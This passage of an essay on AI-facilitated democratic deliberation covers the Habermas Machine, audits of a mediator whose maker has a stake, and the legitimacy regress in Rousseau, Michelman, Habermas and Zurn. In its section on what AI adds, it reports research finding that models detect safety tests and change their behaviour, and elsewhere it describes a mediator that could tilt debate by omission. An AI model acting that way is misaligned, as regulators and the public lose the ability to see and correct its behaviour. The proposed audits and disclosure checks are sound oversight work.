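Summarising gives a model further control over the agenda, because a point the summary omits is unlikely to come up again. Weinberg warns that AI summaries tend to understate disagreements and leave out uncommon views. In a group of five, a member will probably notice a missing point and can object at the criticism stage, but most of 10,000 online commenters will never check for omissions.

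### The case for scale and equal hearing

Supporters emphasise that AI could let many more people take part. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) notes that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. Each extra participant in a deliberation supported by AI requires only a little more computing. If everyone affected could take part, Lafont's objection that assemblies exclude nearly everybody would be much weaker. Private written contributions also prevent confident speakers from dominating.

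Tessler and colleagues tested only groups of up to five. For larger numbers, the designers propose working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. Residents could read the statements at every level and see where a point had dropped out. But if each level kept a minority's main point 80% of the time, the point would survive all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

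An equal hearing also depends on who agrees to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 1,850 Germans surveyed were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. In a debate about AI rules, this reluctance could keep away the people who trust AI least.

Lazar and Manuali would keep language models away from formal democratic decisions. They argue that people with unequal power and deep disagreements need fair, transparent procedures to settle them, and that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves and shouldn't be automated. They would instead use the models to help people find information, organise and hold leaders to account. Enríquez and colleagues accept this division, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues say the Habermas Machine should only make proposals, which people can reject.

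The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to, but advisory texts can still have a lot of power. For example, a council that reads only an AI summary of 10,000 comments makes the formal decision itself, but it knows nothing about the comments beyond what the summary includes.

### Safeguards when the mediator's maker has a stake

Google would have an interest in the result if its system mediated a debate about rules for AI. Palomo Hernández suggests that even publicity about the Habermas Machine serves this interest, because people who see AI as less risky may demand less regulation. Nobody has shown that the machine favours Google, and Finke and Casper found no significant partiality towards the company in Google models' answers to press questions. But a mediator could bias a debate without praising anyone, for instance by omitting any mention of licences from every draft.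 Members could not reliably detect this from the statements they received.

One safeguard is to require the supplier to publish its models, their instructions and the voting rule, and to keep a record of every draft and predicted ranking. Outsiders could then rerun the process to test it for bias. They would need to do this as well as read the code, because a bias could come from the model's training. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes a sample "system card" for the Habermas Machine, a public description of how it works and what it needs. The card includes a warning that the machine does not inform participants about the issue.

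A public body could also train its own mediator. The designers have released their questions and the participants' feedback. Their small, specially trained model performed better than a prompted version of Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Weinberg recommends investing in open-source public platforms, partly because private suppliers can change or discontinue theirs.

Participants can do some of the checking. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings, so that someone like Chloe could correct a mistake before it affected the result.

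Auditors independent of the supplier could compare a random sample of statements with the original opinions. If the machine dropped a minority's main point in 5% of groups, auditors who checked 60 groups would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A slight change of emphasis would be harder to recognise.

Organisers could look for subtler effects by randomly assigning some groups to human facilitators and comparing the results. But if the machine reduced support for licences from 60% to 55%, they would need about 1,500 people with each kind of mediator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if members of a group influenced one another. With an assembly of 40, they could detect only a very large shift.

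A cheaper test would be to give the same written opinions to the company's system, an independent model and human writers. Judges who did not know the source of each statement could then look for what it left out.

All these checks take skill and persistence. Weinberg writes that public bodies largely lack the technical staff to evaluate such tools, and routinely waive their audit rights or use them poorly. But a council can write the safeguards into its contract with the supplier without waiting for a law on AI, or use human facilitators if the supplier refuses.

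## Whether the circle defeats legitimacy: arguments and replies

When a council writes safeguards for an AI mediator into a contract, residents could ask whether a fair debate led to the choice of safeguards, and then who chose the rules of that debate. Political theorists met this difficulty long before AI, when they tried to explain how a people could found a state and give itself laws.

### Rousseau's paradox and Michelman's regress

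Rousseau held in *The Social Contract* (1762) that the people who obey the laws ought to be their author. But good laws often demand sacrifices now for benefits later, and a new people may see why those sacrifices are worthwhile only after good laws have made them public-spirited. For such a people to choose well at the start, "the effect would have to become the cause", with public spirit coming before the laws that create it.

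Rousseau's solution to the circle is the legislator, a wise outsider who drafts the laws but has no power to enact them. The citizens must approve the draft in a free vote. Lycurgus gave up the throne before giving his country its laws, and many Greek towns asked foreigners to draft theirs. Both precautions make it harder for drafters to serve themselves. An AI company that writes the constitution for its own model neither gives up its power over the model first nor asks an outsider to do the drafting.

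The legislator must also win over citizens who will not understand the reasons for the draft, because good laws have not yet shaped them. Rousseau's legislators therefore attribute their own wisdom to the gods, "persuading without convincing". On the deliberative account, the resulting law is not legitimate, because citizens who vote for it in the false belief that a god wrote it have been manipulated.

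Frank Michelman, an American legal scholar, found a version of the puzzle that arises even if the citizens are wise and well informed. Zurn (2010) explains it this way in *The Logic of Legitimacy*. People who meet to adopt a constitution need rules about who may take part, who sets the agenda and how votes count. Unfair rules would spoil the outcome, so the people should approve the rules first. But they need a procedure for approving the rules, and that procedure also needs approval, and so on without end.

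Real foundings have had this flaw. Iraq's voters approved a constitution in October 2005 under ratification rules that the occupying authority had imposed. Consultations that AI companies run have a similar weakness, since participants may answer freely but the company sets the terms.

### Habermas's answer and Honig's doubt

Michelman thought the regress could stop only where nearly everybody shares some basic principles of government, and reaching that agreement might take generations. Habermas also appeals to time, but he relies on people's ability to learn from mistakes. In a reply to Michelman, which Zurn quotes, he describes a democratic constitution as a "tradition-building project". The founders make a flawed start, and later generations use the rights in the constitution to find and fix the flaws. This escapes the regress only if people can understand their history, including its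 setbacks, as "a self-correcting learning process".

In Britain, for example, an unfair procedure produced a fairer one in 1918, when a parliament that only men had elected gave some women the vote. Women had been able to organise, publish and march before they could vote.

Honig (2007), in *Between Decision and Deliberation*, doubts that deliberative theorists such as Habermas can resolve or manage Rousseau's paradox. She argues that it recurs every day, not just at the founding of a state, where Rousseau seems to confine it. New citizens grow up, immigrants arrive and existing citizens disagree about what citizenship requires, while institutions shape all of them in ways they did not choose. A legislator makes the problem worse, because citizens who depend on an outsider's guidance are less free and less equal.

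This is a problem for Habermas because a constitution helps to form the people who judge whether it has improved. Zurn notes that Americans now almost universally accept the 1954 ruling against racially segregated public schools, which was controversial at the time. Most people would call that learning, and they can explain what was wrong with segregation. But widespread agreement alone would not prove that people had learned, because institutions can also teach people to accept an injustice. Honig thinks democratic politics has to begin in the middle of things, without the universal justification that deliberative theorists look for, but she does not conclude that democracy is impossible.

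### What AI adds to the old problem

Voters can ask a chatbot about the laws that should govern chatbots, whereas a constitution can't answer questions about whether to amend it. Rousseau's remarks on factions suggest why this matters. He thought that the small differences between citizens' judgements cancel out, provided that no association grows large enough to dominate the rest. If one does, its private opinion is mistaken for the will of the people. A few widely used chatbots could have a similar effect even if their users never joined an association.

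AI systems also change in response to the debate about them, because developers train models partly on public text, which includes arguments about how to regulate them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes a more troubling adaptation, in which recent models detect safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their behaviour. If a company keeps the workings of a simple sentencing tool secret, a court can solve the problem by ordering the company to disclose them. But even full access to a model that behaves differently when tested may not show how it will behave with the public.

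Disclosure also achieves less when a company sets the standards for its own models, runs the tests and interprets the results. Rost's evidence for this is limited because one person rated only six arrangements for governing AI and other technologies. Rost presents the patterns as hypotheses and cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. The access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators in September 2026 should help, although the companies choose the evaluators.

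### The comparison with media law

Private ownership of the means of debate is much older than AI. *Habermas's Case for Democracy* says that constitutional rights partly secured the early public sphere Habermas described. The newspapers and journals of that public sphere helped shape opinion about the laws that governed them.

A British dispute shows how this can go wrong. In 2011 the *Guardian* reported that the *News of the World* had hacked a murdered schoolgirl's phone. The government set up a public inquiry under the judge Brian Leveson, and in 2013 Parliament passed a provision to encourage publishers to join an approved regulator. The provision could have made publishers that didn't join pay their opponents' legal costs, even in cases the publishers won. Most national newspapers opposed it, no government brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

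Many readers learned about the provision from companies it would have bound. The newspapers had a serious argument, that the rule threatened press freedom, but they also had an obvious interest and a large audience. Still, the debate remained open. A newspaper had exposed the scandal, and broadcasters, which have a legal duty of impartiality, covered the dispute.

If the circle made every norm for AI illegitimate, most laws on newspapers, broadcasting and elections would be illegitimate too. That is a good reason to doubt the argument, but AI still raises two concerns that newspapers don't. A chatbot gives millions of people private answers, which rivals can't see, quote and reply to as they can with a newspaper article. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so a regulator may not see what users see, whereas a newspaper's regulator sees the same pages as its readers.

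### Good enough conditions

One reply is that a debate can confer some legitimacy without fully meeting the deliberative conditions. Zurn argues that the regress depends on treating legitimacy like legal validity, which a rule either has or lacks. He thinks legitimacy is more like moral autonomy, which people achieve by degrees, over time and never perfectly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a debate meets 50% of the standard set by the conditions, and that each rule it produces closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The level rises to 60%, then 68%, then 74%, even though the debate was not ideal at the start. If each rule instead widens the gap by a fifth, the level falls to 40%, then 28%, then 14%. Both debates start at 50%, so anyone judging their legitimacy needs to know whether they are improving or getting worse.

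The difficulty is who decides what counts as good enough. Zurn acknowledges that a despot could claim to be approaching the democratic ideal from a lower starting point. An AI company could likewise defend a weak rule by saying that no debate is perfect. Setting a fixed minimum doesn't help much. If a state were legitimate only while no more than 5% of its criminal convictions were unjust, a single DNA exoneration could end everyone's duty to obey it.

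Zurn therefore asks for evidence that a political system has corrected its mistakes, and that it still has the features that let it correct them. For AI, good evidence would be a case in which the public learned that a company had misled it and then changed the rule.

Zurn's account applies to whole systems of government rather than single laws. This helps with the problem that a developer can't obey a law only to the degree that it is legitimate. If the system as a whole is reasonably legitimate, a law can deserve obedience even when the debate about it was poor. The more important question is then whether AI damages the system's ability to find and correct its mistakes.

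### Norms that any deliberation presupposes

Some norms may not need an earlier debate because every debate already relies on them. A lobbyist might pose as a retired teacher and argue online that people should be free to pose as anyone in political discussions. The post is effective only because readers assume that people are mostly who they claim to be, so the lobbyist relies on the norm that the post attacks. Habermas's ethics uses this kind of conflict, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls performative self-contradiction.

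If this argument works, a legislature could require honesty about who is speaking without waiting for the public to debate AI, and the regress would stop there. But the argument supports a general principle, and a legislature has to pass a specific rule. Michelman noticed that people who agree on a right to free speech still disagree about whether it allows limits on hate speech or campaign spending. He suspected that they had never fully agreed on the right itself.

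People who value honesty could disagree in the same way about whether a political writer may use a pseudonym, or whether a chatbot must disclose its aim as well as the fact that it is an AI. The British experiment on chatbot notices suggests that disclosing the aim makes a large practical difference, but the idea of deliberation does not settle whether the law should require it. Each side might be certain it is right, but as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron puts it, in a passage Zurn quotes, "all we have on earth are opinions or beliefs about objective value". People would still need a procedure for deciding between those opinions.

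Turning a norm of good argument into a law with fines also requires further justification, and the fines could fall on dissidents as well as lobbyists. The argument is most convincing for a narrow rule, such as a ban on sending officials comments from invented citizens, because anyone using the tactic would have to hide it from the people they wanted to persuade.

### Forums with their own protection

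Even without an AI law, organisers of a citizens' assembly can draw members by lot, pay them for their time and invite witnesses who disagree. This counts against the claim that the conditions for deliberation can hold only where AI norms already protect them. An assembly could work out the first protective rules in better conditions than most voters have, and those rules could then improve the wider debate.

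Michelman's regress applies to the assembly too. Somebody has to choose its question, its witnesses and the method of the lottery, and the members can't do this before they are selected. Rousseau's legislator suggests a partial remedy. The people who design the assembly should gain no power or money from its recommendations, and the final decision should belong to voters or their representatives.

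A series of assemblies might do better than one. Zurn describes founders who agree first to form a community, then on how to make decisions, and only later on who should hold authority, so that each stage gives the next a firmer basis. Similarly, one assembly could choose the question and procedure for the next, so the original organisers would have less control each time.

A protected forum can therefore interrupt the circle, but Lafont's objection still applies, and people outside the assembly have to find its reasons convincing.

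### Provisional rules and lock-in

A legislature could also adopt a protective rule before its legitimacy is clear, if later debate has a real chance of undoing it. Rousseau considered it absurd for a people's will to bind itself for the future. For instance, a law might require political chatbots to disclose their aims during a three-year trial. The law would also fund independent research on the results and require a new vote when the trial ended. The rule would start with little deliberative support and gain more if it survived scrutiny.

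If the rule expires unless the legislature renews it, its opponents can end it just by delaying the vote. Reversal can also remove a good protection. From 1949, American regulators required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and air opposing views under the fairness doctrine, but they abolished it in 1987.

Rost's comparison gives some reason to think that regulators can keep rules for AI reversible. It found that the power to correct or stop a system depended more on how institutions were designed than on how capable the system was. A regulator doesn't need to understand how a product works to order a company to withdraw it. The US Food and Drug Administration can recall medical devices that use AI. It can also approve a range of future changes in advance, so that the maker needs a new review only for changes outside that range. A similar scheme for chatbots would allow routine updates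 but require a review before a company made its model much more persuasive.

Some decisions are much harder to undo. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta restricted access to the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A week later the weights had leaked and anyone could download them, so no later vote could retrieve every copy.

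The decisive failure would be lock-in, in which the public can no longer notice that the debate is tilted or can no longer correct it. Provisional rules rely on later approval as evidence that they are good, meaning that the public would endorse them in a fair debate. If a healthy public would renew 80% of good rules and 30% of bad ones, someone who first thought a rule equally likely to be good or bad should consider it about 73% likely to be good after a renewal (0.8 ÷ 1.1). If AI's influence leads the public to renew 95% of good and bad rules alike, the probability stays at 50% however many such votes are held.

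Lock-in would defeat the other replies as well. An imperfect debate could not improve gradually if nobody could learn from its mistakes, and an assembly's advice would change nothing if the public could not recognise its value or get anyone to act on it.

People can also see an injustice clearly but lack the power to end it. The original US constitution barred Congress for twenty years from outlawing the import of slaves, and Zurn points out that no amendment could lift this bar. The constitution also counted three fifths of the slaves when allocating seats in the House of Representatives. This gave slave states extra votes to defend slavery, although the slaves themselves could not vote. Americans abolished slavery only after a civil war, through an amendment whose legality scholars still dispute.

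A bad AI law could entrench itself by less brutal means, such as forbidding states to try stricter rules or stopping independent researchers from studying the systems it covers. Either provision would make the law's faults harder to discover. A legislature that cannot yet be sure of a fair debate should therefore avoid such provisions, even if it gets other details wrong.

Honig's doubt makes lock-in hard to recognise, because all institutions shape the people who judge them. Schools teach children to value democracy, and few people call that lock-in. A reasonable test is whether opponents can still gather evidence, reach an audience and sometimes win. Critics of a school system can publish their complaints and stand for election. If critics of AI systems had no prospect of success by either route, the public's approval of those systems would mean very little.

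### Himmelreich's case against more participation

Some critics reject the demand that creates the problem. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI. Seger and colleagues distinguish wider participation in these decisions from three other aims also called democratising AI: wider use, wider participation in development, and a wider share of the profits. The aims can conflict, since a public with more control over AI might vote to restrict access to it.

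Himmelreich argues that the call for participation does not answer a real need for legitimation and duplicates existing institutions. He also argues that it consumes resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral problems of its own, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

Rost's ratings offer him some support. The FDA, an established agency with strong legal powers, was weak on only one of six measures, while the AI companies' voluntary commitments were weak on all six. But the FDA mostly reviews narrow systems whose performance its staff can check, and it had not authorised any generative AI devices when Rost assessed it.

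Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to sceptics more generally, identifying eight common arguments against democratising AI that they consider plausible at first glance but mistaken. They acknowledge that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means and whether it is desirable.

Himmelreich's argument is compatible with much of the deliberative account, which requires that the public could endorse a rule, not that everyone helps write it. People might well endorse rules from an accountable agency. But a better agency would not remove the circle, because legislators decide its powers and budget after a debate that AI companies can influence, and its staff may depend on those companies for information about their models.

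### Farrell and Han's organised publics

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han disagree with the deliberative account at a more basic level. They think democracy depends mainly on lasting groups, such as parties, movements and civic associations, in which people work out what they want and learn to bargain. Losers accept defeat because they expect another chance to win. A mini-public, which usually meets once and dissolves, can supplement this competition but not replace it.

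One of their examples is the American dispute over an algorithm for deciding which patients should receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the discussion at first but then had to share it with patients and donors' families. The groups had conflicting interests and ideas of fairness, and they took a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept. The patients and families had strong personal stakes and had not been chosen by lot, yet they influenced a complicated technical rule.

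On this view, people who want rules for AI can start organising without waiting for a sound debate. But AI could still weaken the groups they form. A campaign that sends every voter a different AI-written message may win an election without giving its supporters any reason to stay together when their interests diverge.

However, organised groups differ greatly in power. The AI industry's super PACs have far more money than most citizens' groups. Kidney patients also know that they are patients, whereas job applicants may never find out that an algorithm rejected them, and so may never meet others in the same position.

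Competition between groups also needs protection. Losers have reason to keep taking part only if the winners can't rewrite the rules to stay in power, and a group can't bargain well if it doesn't know whom an opponent represents. Farrell and Han's approach therefore needs some norms for AI, and the groups that won earlier contests will have the most influence over those norms.
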